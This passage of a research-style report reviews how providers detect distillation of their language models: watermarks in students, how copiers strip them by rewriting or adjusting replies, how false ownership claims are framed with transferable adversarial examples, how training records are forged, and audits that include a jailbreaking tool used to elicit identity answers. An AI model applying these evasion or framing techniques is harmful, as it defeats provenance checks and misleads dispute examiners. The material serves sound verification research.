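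Chang and colleagues trained their students with LoRA and varied its rank, which sets the size of the addition that LoRA trains. The detection rate rose from 16% at rank 16 to 100% at rank 512. Their main experiment used rank 512, so its results may overstate how well the test would work on more lightly trained students.

Detection can also depend on the teacher's temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. Many services let customers choose it. Lower temperatures leave the watermark fewer choices to influence. When Chang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5, detection at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 88% to 22% with a window of three, but stayed at 99% with a window of one.

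The provider also has to guess what the copier wanted the answers for. Chang and colleagues tested 100 students trained on one collection of mathematics problems, using questions from several sources. These are the detection rates at 1% false positives:

| Test questions | Window of 1 token | Window of 3 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same collection | 100% | 83% |
| MATH, competition problems | 74% | 38% |
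| GSM8K, school word problems | 14% | 10% |
| Programming | 5% | 4% |
| General chat | 1% | 1% |

Even another set of mathematics questions can therefore be too different. With a window of one, the token count was less sensitive to the subject and detected 19% of the student models when tested with programming questions. A provider could test several subjects if it corrected for the extra comparisons.

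### Whether the mark survives later changes

Developers usually modify a model after distillation, for example by compressing it or training it further. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, light compression barely affected detection, and most students remained detectable after reinforcement learning. With a window of three, the test detected 93% to 100% of the students trained with reinforcement learning, depending on the task they were trained on, at a 1% false positive rate.

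Further fine-tuning on clean text reduced detection much more. Training on clean reasoning text brought it down to roughly chance level for every window. After training on mathematics questions in several languages, the test detected 16% of students with a window of one and 4% with a window of three. Both kinds of training also raised the students' average scores on school mathematics, so a copier could have good reason to do this even without knowing about the watermark.

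Sander and colleagues had found a smaller effect in 2024. They trained a student on a mixture with 10% marked text, then fine-tuned it again on human-written text. The p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which was still strong evidence. They had access to the student's next-token scores, while Chang and colleagues' gradient test used only a student's replies.

Chang and colleagues argue that the watermark remains in the weights even when it can no longer be detected in the replies. Part of their evidence comes from comparing two students that differed only in whether their training text was marked. They took the difference between the students' weights as a "watermark direction" and found that at most 5.3% of the weight change from later training was along it. They also cite the test mentioned earlier that used the weights and the original traces, which still detected nearly all the students.

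Neither observation is conclusive. When Chang and colleagues mapped the weights around one marked student, even a small step along the watermark direction could make the signal disappear. A large change to the weights might therefore erase the signal even if only a small share of that change lies along the watermark direction. They also acknowledge in an appendix that the test with the original traces shows only that the student still remembers those traces. When they applied the test to new questions, its detection rate fell by 41 to 87 percentage points. A provider with the weights and the right customer's answers could still prove a connection after clean fine-tuning, but the experiments do not show that the watermark itself survived.

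### Deliberate removal and mixed teachers

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, studied copiers who try to remove the mark. They trained Llama students on 200,000 marked question-and-answer pairs from a GLM teacher. Some copiers changed the text before training, while others adjusted the student's replies afterwards. The table shows the results for a green-token watermark with a window of one, measured on 30,000 tokens. MT-Bench scores conversation out of 10, and the student scored 2.64 before distillation.

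| Countermeasure | Typical p-value | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁷⁸ | 3.99 |
| General rewriting of the training text | 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 |
| Rewriting aimed at the watermark | 0.74 | 2.94 |
| Adjusting the student's replies | 0.012 | 4.02 |

General rewriting left clear evidence. Rewriting aimed at the watermark removed that evidence but also most of the benefit of distillation. Adjusting the replies kept the benefit, and Pan and colleagues conclude that it eliminates the watermark, but their figures leave some doubt. The p-value for adjusted replies fell from about 0.10 with 10,000 tokens to 0.03 with 20,000 and 0.012 with 30,000, while for an unmarked student it stayed between 0.36 and 0.48. A provider with a larger sample might therefore have found the watermark.

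Rewriting may also hurt a student's performance less than these results suggest. Chang and colleagues tested this on mathematical traces with a more recent model. Light rewriting left the watermark detectable, but after heavier rewriting their test detected at most a third of students, even at a 5% false positive rate. The students trained on rewritten traces scored above 77% on GSM8K, compared with 68% to 69% for those trained on the originals. A watermark is therefore poor protection against a copier who expects one and is willing to rewrite the answers before training on them.

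Training on text from several teachers can weaken the watermarks even if no one tries to remove them. Pan and colleagues combined equal amounts of text from two teachers with different kinds of watermark. The p-value for detecting the first watermark rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁸, and for the second from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003. In an artificial case where the two teachers had exactly opposite green tokens, the watermarks cancelled out and neither was detectable. Detection became steadily harder as they added more teachers with random keys, while the student's performance stayed about the same.

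### Watermarks already in use

A provider is unlikely to watermark all its answers if customers notice a drop in quality. In *TextSeal*, Sander and colleagues found little sign of such a drop. Across twelve benchmarks, average scores with and without the watermark differed by at most 0.2 points, although scores on programming tasks fell slightly. They also asked people to compare 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages. People preferred the watermarked answer 643 times and the unmarked answer 620 times, and rated the rest as ties.

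According to the same paper, the mark also passes to students. Chang and colleagues used TextSeal as their standard watermark, so their detection rates, based on 1,200 students per window size, show how often the mark can be detected in students. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) has since raised the detection rate for marked 100-token answers by 8 to 22 percentage points, at a 0.1% false positive rate and with equally varied output. Students may not be easier to detect as a result, because in the experiments with wider windows, a mark could be clear in a teacher's text and almost absent from a student's.

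Some large providers already watermark their text. Pan and colleagues note that Google uses SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbots. Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic embeds watermarks in text from Claude models released since August 2026. They also say that new regulation encourages watermarking, citing the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

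*TextSeal* says such rules are meant to make AI-generated text recognisable by machine, and lists detecting unauthorised distillation as a separate use of watermarks. Neither *TextSeal* nor Chang and colleagues' paper reports that Anthropic or the Commission intended these marks to reveal distillation. A mark added for labelling could still reveal it, but how well would depend on the mark's window, its strength and how much marked text a student trained on. To find out, a provider would have to train students on its own marked answers and test them.

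Anthropic's watermark also came too late for the dispute with the three Chinese laboratories. Anthropic published its accusations months before August 2026, so the answers at issue came from models released before watermarking began.

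## False accusations and procedures for settling a dispute

The tests described so far mostly assume that the accuser is honest. But a company that wants to damage a rival, or collect licence fees from it, has a motive to construct evidence that makes an independent model look copied. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that such evidence is easy to construct against image classifiers.

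### How to frame an independent model

Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 watermarks and fingerprints and found that an ownership claim has the same general form in all of them. The owner keeps a set of test inputs, the expected answers and any extra information the test needs. The owner also publishes a timestamped commitment, which is a short code computed from these items, the source model and the owner's name. The code does not reveal the items, and nobody can change them later without changing the code.

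In a dispute, a judge checks that the source and the suspect both give the expected answers often enough, and that the commitment is genuine and older than any from the suspect's developer. Most published schemes do not mention timestamps. Liu and colleagues added them to make their own attack harder.

A timestamp stops a dishonest accuser from building evidence around a finished model, but the accuser can still register evidence that almost any model would match. With a backdoor watermark, the accuser skips the training that plants the secret labels and instead alters ordinary pictures until the source model mislabels them. Separately trained classifiers share many weaknesses, so a rival's future model will probably mislabel the pictures in the same way. To improve the odds, the accuser trains several more models and adjusts the pictures until they fool all of them. With conferrable examples,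 the accuser omits the step that makes reference models disagree with the source model.

Liu and colleagues tried this against six schemes, using 100 pictures for each. The table gives results for five of them on CIFAR-10, where the accuser's and suspect's models had different architectures and shared no training pictures. The strict cut-off is the lowest match rate among models extracted from the source. The mixed cut-off, which they consider the most sensible in practice, also takes independent models into account.

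| Scheme | Mixed cut-off | Strict cut-off | Match rate of the independent suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi's backdoor watermark | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| Entangled watermark | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| Li's watermark, designed to resist forgery | 61.5% | 100% | 94.3% |
| DAWN | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| Conferrable examples | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% |

The sixth scheme, dataset inference, also flagged the suspect. Across all three datasets, every false claim passed the mixed cut-off. The strict cut-off rejected the claims based on Li's watermark on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the DAWN claim shown in the table.

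One target was Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face-analysis service. Although the accuser knew neither its architecture nor its training data, Rekognition matched 68% of the registered pictures, enough to pass even the strict cut-off for every scheme. For CIFAR-10, preparing the evidence took a little over three hours on one graphics processor, mostly to train the ten extra models. An accuser whose own model had 75% accuracy could still pass the mixed cut-offs against a suspect model with 86%.

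### Why a judge cannot easily recognise false evidence

An adversarial example is transferable if it fools models other than the one it was made for. A judge who sees only inputs and answers can't distinguish such an example from honest evidence, because the source and the suspect give the same wrong answer. Rejecting all false claims would therefore require detecting transferable adversarial examples or training models that resist them. Neither problem has a general solution, so Liu and colleagues conclude that preventing false claims is equally hard.

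An innocent developer could try to protect a model from false accusations with adversarial training. In one test, this reduced the match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the mixed cut-off for Adi's watermark. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%, and adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as standard training. It also removes legitimate fingerprints from real surrogates, so a judge could mistake this precaution for an attempt to hide copying.

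An accuser could instead give a cryptographic proof that it followed the scheme's rules when it made the test inputs. This fails for a watermark because the accuser may choose any pictures, including adversarial ones, before the proof begins. For a fingerprint, the proof would also have to cover the source model's training, which Liu and colleagues think would take far too much computation.

All of this assumes that the accuser chooses the evidence. A scheme can restrict that choice, or give it to someone else.

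### Fixing the target in advance

*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines a false claim attack as one in which a malicious developer tries to claim an independent model by registering fraudulent test samples that pass verification. It also reports a version that uses unusually easy pictures. Some fingerprints treat two models as related if their outputs on the test pictures are similar, and every competent model gives the same answer to a very easy picture with high confidence. In one case, using such pictures reduced the measured distance between the source and an independent model from 0.131 to 0.093, while models derived from the source averaged 0.108. The independent model came closer than the derived models' average in only three of the six combinations of method and dataset.

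Shao and colleagues' remedy is to require the suspect model's answers to encode a message that the owner registered beforehand. In their experiments, the message was a black-and-white logo of 16 × 16 pixels, or 256 bits. The owner slightly alters a set of pictures until the source model and some models derived from it reproduce the logo. In one version, each bit depends on how similar a model's outputs are for a picture before and after it is altered.

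An unrelated model should get about half of the bits wrong. The examiner accepts a claim only if at most 31.6% are wrong, or 80 of the 256. If each bit were a fair coin toss, an unrelated model would pass with probability

$$\sum_{d=0}^{80}\binom{256}{d}\left(\frac12\right)^{256}\le 10^{-9}$$

The method identified all 48 derived models, including eight built by model extraction, and wrongly flagged none of the 144 comparisons with independent models. Five earlier black-box fingerprints wrongly flagged 4% to 40% of these comparisons. However, the 144 comparisons reuse the same 48 models, and in two-thirds of the comparisons the suspect descended from a model trained on different pictures from the source (dogs instead of flowers, or the reverse). A harder test would use more independent models trained on the same data as the source.

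The one-in-a-billion bound applies to random test pictures, not to ones that a dishonest accuser has optimised. When Shao and colleagues optimised the pictures to make independent models reproduce the logo too, it barely helped, but they acknowledge that they haven't proved their method resists this attack. The coin-toss assumption can also fail. When the examiner saw only each model's top label, independent models got 37% to 40% of the bits wrong on average instead of the expected 50%, which put them much closer to the cut-off.

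Shao and colleagues found that a message of random noise worked as well as a logo. If a registry accepted noise, an accuser could find out which bits independent models tend to produce and register those. Their adaptive attack kept the message fixed, so they did not test this. The registry could prevent it by choosing the message itself.

The method was also applied to two small language models, GPT-2 and BERT, with error rates of at most 19%. No false positive rate was reported for unrelated language models, so these results are weak support for using the method in a dispute over a chatbot.

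### Choosing the evidence after seeing the suspect

Without a timestamp, an accuser can fit the evidence to a particular suspect. *SELF* (2025) demonstrates this on a language-model fingerprint called HuRef. An accuser holding Llama2-7B found input tokens that made the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look very similar to it, without altering either model. The attack used a version of HuRef called ICS, the weight fingerprint that raised no false alarms in Tang and colleagues' comparison, where the inputs had not been chosen to produce a match.

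A watermark key gives an accuser the same opportunity. If a suspect is innocent, each randomly chosen key has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a p-value of 0.001 or less. An accuser who tries *K* keys and reports only the best one reaches that level with probability

$$1-(1-0.001)^K$$

An accuser who tests 1,000 keys against an innocent suspect has a 63% chance of finding at least one with a p-value of 0.001 or lower, and with 10,000 keys the chance is over 99.9%. With the rank test of Chang and colleagues, the accuser could get a p-value of 0.001 against any suspect in one run, by testing 1,000 keys and naming the highest-ranking one as its own. Random search could not realistically produce a p-value of 10⁻³⁰, but an accuser could still get one by putting marked text in the prompts and counting the suspect's repetitions of it.

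Registering a single key in advance prevents this search. If a provider registers many keys, the examiner should multiply the p-value by the number of keys, because the provider could otherwise reveal only the one that happens to fit. The examiner can also ask customers for answers they received before the dispute, which should carry the key's mark if the provider used it.

A third party could also frame a developer by imitating a provider's watermark. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) describes how someone who runs a watermarked model could learn parts of the secret rule for common word sequences and use them to suppress the mark. The same knowledge should also let them write text that carries the mark, though the paper considers only suppression. An innocent developer who trained on enough of this text could fail the provider's test. More simply, the third party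 could buy real answers from the provider and hide them in a public dataset. A timestamp does not help in either case, because the key is genuine and the provider is honest. The provider could check its logs and find that it never served the imitated text, but the bought answers would match its records.

### A procedure for disputes

Several papers propose parts of a fair procedure, mostly for disputes over copied models. The steps below combine these proposals with some inferences about what else a distillation dispute would need.

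1. **The provider registers its evidence before the suspect's release.** Liu and colleagues and Shao and colleagues both require a timestamped commitment to the source model and the evidence, which prevents the accuser from tailoring the evidence to a finished rival. By inference, the provider should also commit regularly to its stored answers, so that it cannot invent old ones later.

2. **A neutral examiner runs the test.** For fingerprints, Liu and colleagues suggest that the examiner also create the test inputs, which takes away the accuser's chance to use adversarial ones. In *iSeal* (2025), only the judge holds and sends the prompts. This also keeps them from the suspect's developer, who could otherwise train the model to stop giving the telltale answers.

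3. **The examiner runs the same test on control models.** Liu and colleagues would reject a claim if the evidence also flags models that the examiner trained independently. Controls also protect against honest mistakes, because unrelated models may answer ordinary questions identically from public knowledge, as *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out. In a distillation case, the controls should include students of other teachers. An accuser who files many claims could learn how to get past the controls, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting claims or making them costly.

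4. **The examiner draws fresh prompts once both models are fixed.** This step is mostly inference. It prevents the accuser from choosing prompts that happen to favour its case, and the suspect's developer from preparing for known ones. Some tests can do without it. The training-order test of Kuditipudi and colleagues remains valid even if everyone knows the text and the method, so outsiders could repeat it.

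5. **The examiner states the cut-off and the error rate before seeing any results.** Liu and colleagues want one cut-off for all claims, set before the first claim arrives, so that nobody can adjust it to reach a desired verdict. By inference, the examiner should also publish every test it ran and correct for their number. If the error rate comes from control models, their number limits how low it can be.

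Two developers may also claim the same weights. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) settles this in favor of the developer who can show its planted answers in the earliest public version of the model. The test uses ten secret questions, each with an answer chosen from 256 candidates, and a model passes if it gives at least two of the chosen answers. If an unrelated model matched each answer one time in 256, it would pass about once in 1,500 attempts. Who came first rarely matters in a distillation dispute, because both sides usually agree on who trained the suspect model and disagree about its training data.

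The main obstacle, which Shao and colleagues acknowledge, is that no trusted registry exists yet. They suggest that an intellectual property office or an AI regulator could run one.

### Training records as a defence

An honest developer could also defend itself by documenting how it trained its model. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that developers keep a record during training of the weights at regular intervals, the examples used at each step, hashes (short codes) of those examples, and the training settings. A verifier repeats the training between some of the saved points and checks that the results match the recorded weights, apart from small random differences that hardware introduces.

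The starting weights must either look random or come with their own record. Without this rule, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim to have started from lucky random weights.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training the model. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) soon showed a way to do it with less. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) then introduced forgeries that took a fraction of the work of earlier ones and succeeded under different verification settings. It concludes that nobody can build a provably secure version of proof-of-learning without a better understanding of how training works. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) describes another method, in which the forger invents the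 sequence of weights first and then finds data to fit it.

A copier could hide distillation by forging a training record that replaces the provider's answers with harmless text. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) discusses how a model with two acceptable records containing different data would seem both to have trained on an example and not to have. Even if forgery were as expensive as training, a copier with enough money could still do it.

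Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, make such substitutions harder by computing the random seed for training from the dataset. The developer hashes every example, joins the hashes to a short number it chooses, and hashes the resulting string to get the seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character in any example changes both completely, so the saved weights no longer fit the altered dataset.

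The verifier checks the order of the training data with a memorisation test, which relies on the same effect as the training-order test of Kuditipudi and colleagues. Each saved version of the model should be unusually good at predicting the examples used just before it was saved. With 1% of the data, the check takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. Choi and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 and on Pythia models with up to a billion weights.

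The method's weak point is undeclared data. The verifier cannot test whether a model memorised text that the verifier doesn't know about. Repeating a stretch of training would reveal any extra data used in it, but the verifier can repeat only a few stretches. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss a modest amount of data added in a few places. This gap is serious here because Rawat and colleagues found that a test could identify the teacher of students trained on only 32 examples. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the training data is not known in advance. A year later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed secure training records as an unsolved problem and noted that Choi and colleagues had tested only single attacks, not combinations.

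**Progress in 2025 and 2026.** *PoLO* (2025) proposes a chain of watermarks instead of saving and replaying training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) still uses replay but records every update. Its system stores a compact summary of the weights before and after each update and a hash of the data, and replays a random 1% of updates during training. With a model of two billion weights, training took at most 19% longer. The system detected added, removed and replaced data almost every time once the amount was large enough to matter for poisoning attacks, in which someone plants harmful training examples.

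Small additions could still go undetected. If only a replay would expose a falsified update, the chance of catching at least one of *k* such updates is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. Fine-tuning for one pass over 1,000 answers in batches of 32 takes about 32 updates, so the chance is roughly 28%. An examiner could insist on replaying every update in such a short stage. The fast version also relies on a disguised program running on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot tamper with it.

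Zero-knowledge proofs could remove some of the need for this trust, because they let a developer prove a statement about its training without revealing the data or weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every training step from less computationally demanding ones that show only that the finished weights reach a claimed score on chosen inputs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses the second kind, with a statement that covers the architecture, the weights and the test text. It would not help a developer accused of distillation, because it does not show what the model trained on.

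### Can a record show that a teacher was not used?

Even a perfect record shows only which text a model trained on, not who or what wrote it, because a sentence has the same hash whether it came from a person or a chatbot. A developer who trained openly on a provider's answers would have a valid record. To show that the answers were absent, an examiner would have to search the recorded data for them.

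A provider could supply its stored answers for comparison with the developer's training data. Liu and Sharma's certificates let a verifier ask whether a given sample was in that data. ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), lets auditors run a function of their choice on data the developer has committed to. That function could presumably count matches with the stored answers. It would find exact copies, but could miss answers the developer had reworded or reasoning traces rebuilt by a helper model.

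If the provider watermarks its answers, the examiner could look for the watermark in the training text. This should be far easier than finding it in a student model's replies, though heavy rewriting could remove it.

A teacher's grades leave no text to search, so the record would have to show where each grade came from. Many developers also start from someone else's open model, and that model's earlier teachers remain unknown unless it has a complete record too.

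Dates could provide a stronger defence. If a developer committed to its entire dataset before the source model existed, and a complete record shows that it used no other data, grades or borrowed weights, the model cannot have learned from the source. Few developers can probably show this, since most keep adding new data and the record has to begin before training does.

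## Audits of released language models

Researchers who train the student models themselves know which teacher a test should identify. Outsiders auditing a company's released model rarely know whether it had a teacher at all. They can measure how closely it resembles another model, but they usually cannot check whether training on that model's outputs caused the resemblance.

### Models that name the wrong developer

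A crude sign of distillation is a model that names another company when asked who made it. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, named OpenAI as its developer in replies to users. iFlytek blamed public training data that contained OpenAI links. Google's Gemini-Pro, when asked in Chinese, identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes these cases and reports similar confusion in 7 of 27 models. *Just Ask* (2026) reports it in 11 of 41. Of those 11 models, five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic; some named more than one.

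A language model has no record of its own origin, so when asked which model it is, it predicts likely text, as it does for any other question. If its developer trained it on a teacher's answers, some of them may have included the teacher's name. But a model can also learn the same names from chatbot conversations posted on the web, and the company running the service may have put another name in the system prompt. Sometimes a model that gives another model's name is correct, because the service is running a different model from the one it advertises. *Forty Questions* (2026), which identifies models from one-word answers, checked 96 services and found one such substitution, with two other cases unresolved.

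Li and colleagues compared the outputs of the confused models with those of other models, found clear differences, and attributed the confusion to hallucination. The differences are good evidence that the confused models are not relabelled copies, but weaker evidence against distillation, since a student trained on a limited number of its teacher's answers could still differ from the teacher on most prompts.

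In *STEMMA* (unrelated to the *Stemma* test for pairs of models), Gopala Krishna and Jain (2026) questioned 16 recent models indirectly about their identity. One prompt asks the model to imagine a museum exhibit about itself and complete the label "This creation was developed by". MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a wrong identity in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. The rate fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus. It seems unlikely that both developers removed most of a teacher's influence in a single update. Gopala Krishna and Jain suggest that the newer versions had more training about their own identity, and they call their results correlative. Some of their prompts invite the model to guess a famous company, and an AI judge assigned all the final verdicts.

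A model naming itself correctly is also weak evidence of independence, because a developer can teach a model its name with a few examples. The fine-tuning data for *DeepSeek-R1* included "self-cognition" examples. Models from the companies that complain of being copied also misidentify themselves occasionally. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, but OpenAI's o4-mini once identified itself as Claude Instant.

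### Two scores for distillation

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to quantify such observations. Their first score uses a jailbreaking tool that repeatedly rewrites prompts to get around a model's training. The tool started with 50 questions about the model's developer, location and technology, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. The strict version of the score is the share of attempts in which the model identified itself as another known model.

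GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave suspicious answers most often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. About a third of Qwen-Max's strict cases involved Claude. But the prompts may have produced many of the suspicious answers. On a harder version of the score, which ignores prompts containing identity-related keywords, DeepSeek-V3's rate fell from 25% to 7% and R1's from 29% to 5%.

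For the second score, an AI judge rated how closely each model's answers resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar). The prompts covered general reasoning, mathematics and following instructions.

| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, earlier version | 4.24 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.17 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 |
| Phi-4 | 4.05 |
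| GLM-4-Plus | 4.05 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 |
| Doubao | 3.72 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 3.63 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that most well-known models are highly distilled, except Claude, Doubao and Gemini. Their own results give several reasons to doubt this conclusion.

Lee and colleagues describe Microsoft's Phi-4 as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, so it should have been an easy case. However, it ranked below DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models on similarity, although it ranked first on the mathematics prompts alone. On the identity test, it mostly named Microsoft, or both Microsoft and OpenAI.

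DeepSeek says it trained R1's published student models on R1's outputs, so they provide a second check on the similarity score. On mathematics prompts, six of them scored between 3.2 and 3.8 for similarity to R1. R1 scored 4.68 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview, slightly higher than OpenAI's o1-mini did. If the score measured distillation, R1 would have learned far more from o1-preview than its students learned from R1. More probably, strong models write similar solutions to mathematics problems, and small students can't match their teacher's solutions.

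The identity score has a similar problem. After instruction tuning, it fell from 21% to 0.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 29% to 8% for Llama 3.1-70B. Lee and colleagues read this as a sign that base models are more distilled. But a tuned model is made from the base model, so it inherits whatever the base model learned from other models. The scores probably fell because the tuned models had learned their own names better.

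Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen model on their evaluation data, and its similarity score rose with each pass. Imitation can therefore raise the score, but a model might also score high without it. To rule that out, they would have needed scores for equally capable models that had never learned from GPT-4o.

### Three unresolved cases

Rawat and colleagues applied their baseline-checkpoint score to three model releases whose training is disputed or unknown. They had used the score to identify the correct teacher for all 19 students in their main experiment.

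**QwQ-32B.** Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024 and the finished QwQ-32B in March 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so its outputs were available before the finished model came out. With the preview as the baseline, R1 ranked first on both sets of prompts, well ahead of the next candidate.

This is the strongest of the three results because the baseline is a close relative that already wrote long reasoning traces, so learning to reason at length cannot explain the whole change. But the choice of candidates favoured R1. GPT-OSS and the two Claude Opus models on the list came out after QwQ-32B, and of the earlier candidates, only R1's full reasoning was available. A model trained on the outputs of an unlisted reasoning model might also have matched R1 best. R1's text could also have reached the Qwen team through a public dataset.

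For DeepSeek-R1, o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. The baseline was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which is older and much smaller than DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1 was trained from. The comparison therefore also reflects everything V3-Base learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text, including web pages on which DeepSeek noticed answers from OpenAI's models. It cannot show whether any influence from o1 came from that pretraining or from R1's later training.

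DeepSeek says it generated the first reasoning examples for that later training with R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational first-person style, language models rewrote others in the same style, and people checked the results. Stanford CRFM gave the company no credit for disclosing how it acquires data, partly because DeepSeek has not fully described the data used between V3 and R1. Repeating the test with V3-Base as the baseline would at least separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

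OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models have no suitable earlier version, so Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, from 2019, as the baseline. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest as possible teachers. This is weak evidence that OpenAI trained on the outputs of these Chinese models, because GPT-2 XL predates modern reasoning models and almost any reasoning model should predict R1's long traces much better than GPT-2 XL does. OpenAI's own o1 is a plausible teacher but ranked low, perhaps because OpenAI hides its full traces and the test could use only summaries. Rawat and colleagues included the case mainly to show what happens without a proper baseline.

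They call all three results "a preliminary exploration rather than evidence sufficient to support definitive conclusions".

### The unusual characters of o1

Rawat and colleagues also tested for a habit specific to OpenAI's o1 and o3, which often use characters outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 letters, digits and symbols. They write each o1 answer in two ways. One keeps the original characters, and the other replaces each unusual character with a code, so that a bullet point becomes "\u2022". They then measure how much better the suspect predicts each version than its baseline does:

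$$\Delta = \text{drop in loss on the original} - \text{drop in loss on the coded version}$$

If the loss fell by 0.30 on the original and by 0.24 on the coded version, Δ would be 0.06. A positive value suggests that the suspect model has learned to predict the answers' exact characters, not only their content.

| Model | Δ |
|---|---|
| Four students trained on o1's answers | 0.057 to 0.073 |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned (control) | 0.037 |
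| Gemma-3-27B, two versions (controls) | 0.007 |
| Six other Gemma and Llama controls | −0.073 to 0.002 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, with GPT-OSS-20B as baseline | 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, with GPT-2 XL as baseline | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.94 |

All four students had gaps significantly above zero, but so did the three Gemma-3 controls, which Rawat and colleagues did not expect to have learned from o1. A significance test alone would have flagged three of the nine controls. The size of the positive gaps does separate the students from the controls, but with only nine controls, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 28%. One control had a negative gap as large as the largest student gap, so something other than learning from o1 can shift the measure that far.

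R1's gap is hard to interpret because it is about 13 times the largest gap among the known students and because the measure depends heavily on the baseline. Changing only the baseline moved GPT-OSS-120B's gap by 0.51, about seven times that largest student gap. Part of R1's gap may likewise come from comparing it with a distant predecessor, which had perhaps seen less text containing these characters. Rawat and colleagues call the signal "a cue rather than standalone evidence", partly because they used just 100 questions from one collection.

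### Dependencies that developers have disclosed

Some teacher models can be identified from published documents and code. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents ModSleuth, a system of AI agents that traces a model's ancestry through official papers, model descriptions, datasets and code. It collects the documents for a release, identifies the exact models and datasets they mention, and records each dependency with a supporting passage. It then repeats the process for each of those models and datasets. A separate AI check rejects links that the evidence doesn't support.

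Deciding what counts as a dependency was the hard part. Adhikesaven and colleagues call a dependency direct if the earlier model or dataset affected the new model's training, for example by supplying weights, generating answers or filtering web pages, and indirect if the earlier model or dataset only influenced the developers' decisions, as a model used for evaluation might.

ModSleuth, applied to four unusually well-documented releases (Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3), found 1,060 verified dependencies, or 1,654 including those discovered while investigating related releases. The best general-purpose AI tool tested found 314. Some dependency chains were eight steps long. In the larger count, 350 links involved operations on training data, such as generating or filtering it, and only 28 involved inherited weights. Comparing weights would therefore miss most of the ways models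 influence one another.

The documents for a single release often left out important steps:

- The main paper for DR Tulu, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI, credits OpenAI's models with generating its training data. An appendix also mentions material from another system, ScholarQA, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default.
- Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on a collection of mathematical web pages called FineMath. A classifier chose those pages, and its developers had trained it on ratings from Llama-3-70B. SmolLM3's description does not mention Llama.

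In the second case, Llama's ratings influenced which pages SmolLM3 learned from, but Llama did not write those pages, so a test for its style would probably find nothing. Meta's licence restricts using Llama's output to improve other models, and Adhikesaven and colleagues leave open whether that restriction covers such ratings. They also report that developers did not know about some dependencies, so a developer who denies using a certain model may be honestly mistaken.

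ModSleuth finds only what developers disclose, so its dependency counts are minimums. A company that publishes little will seem to have few dependencies, and comparing counts between companies would penalise those that disclose more. ModSleuth and its checker both rely on Claude, so they might make some of the same mistakes.

### Telling direct distillation from other explanations

A resemblance that survives these checks still has several possible causes, and each calls for a different comparison.

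A suspect model may resemble a teacher because its developers used a public dataset of the teacher's answers, as s1.1-32B's developers did with R1's. An investigator should compare the suspect with models whose developers used the same public data and had no other access to the teacher. If the suspect is no closer to the teacher than those models are, the dataset is enough to explain the resemblance. The teacher's owner can also run a membership test on answers that it sold but that nobody has published, since no public dataset should contain them.

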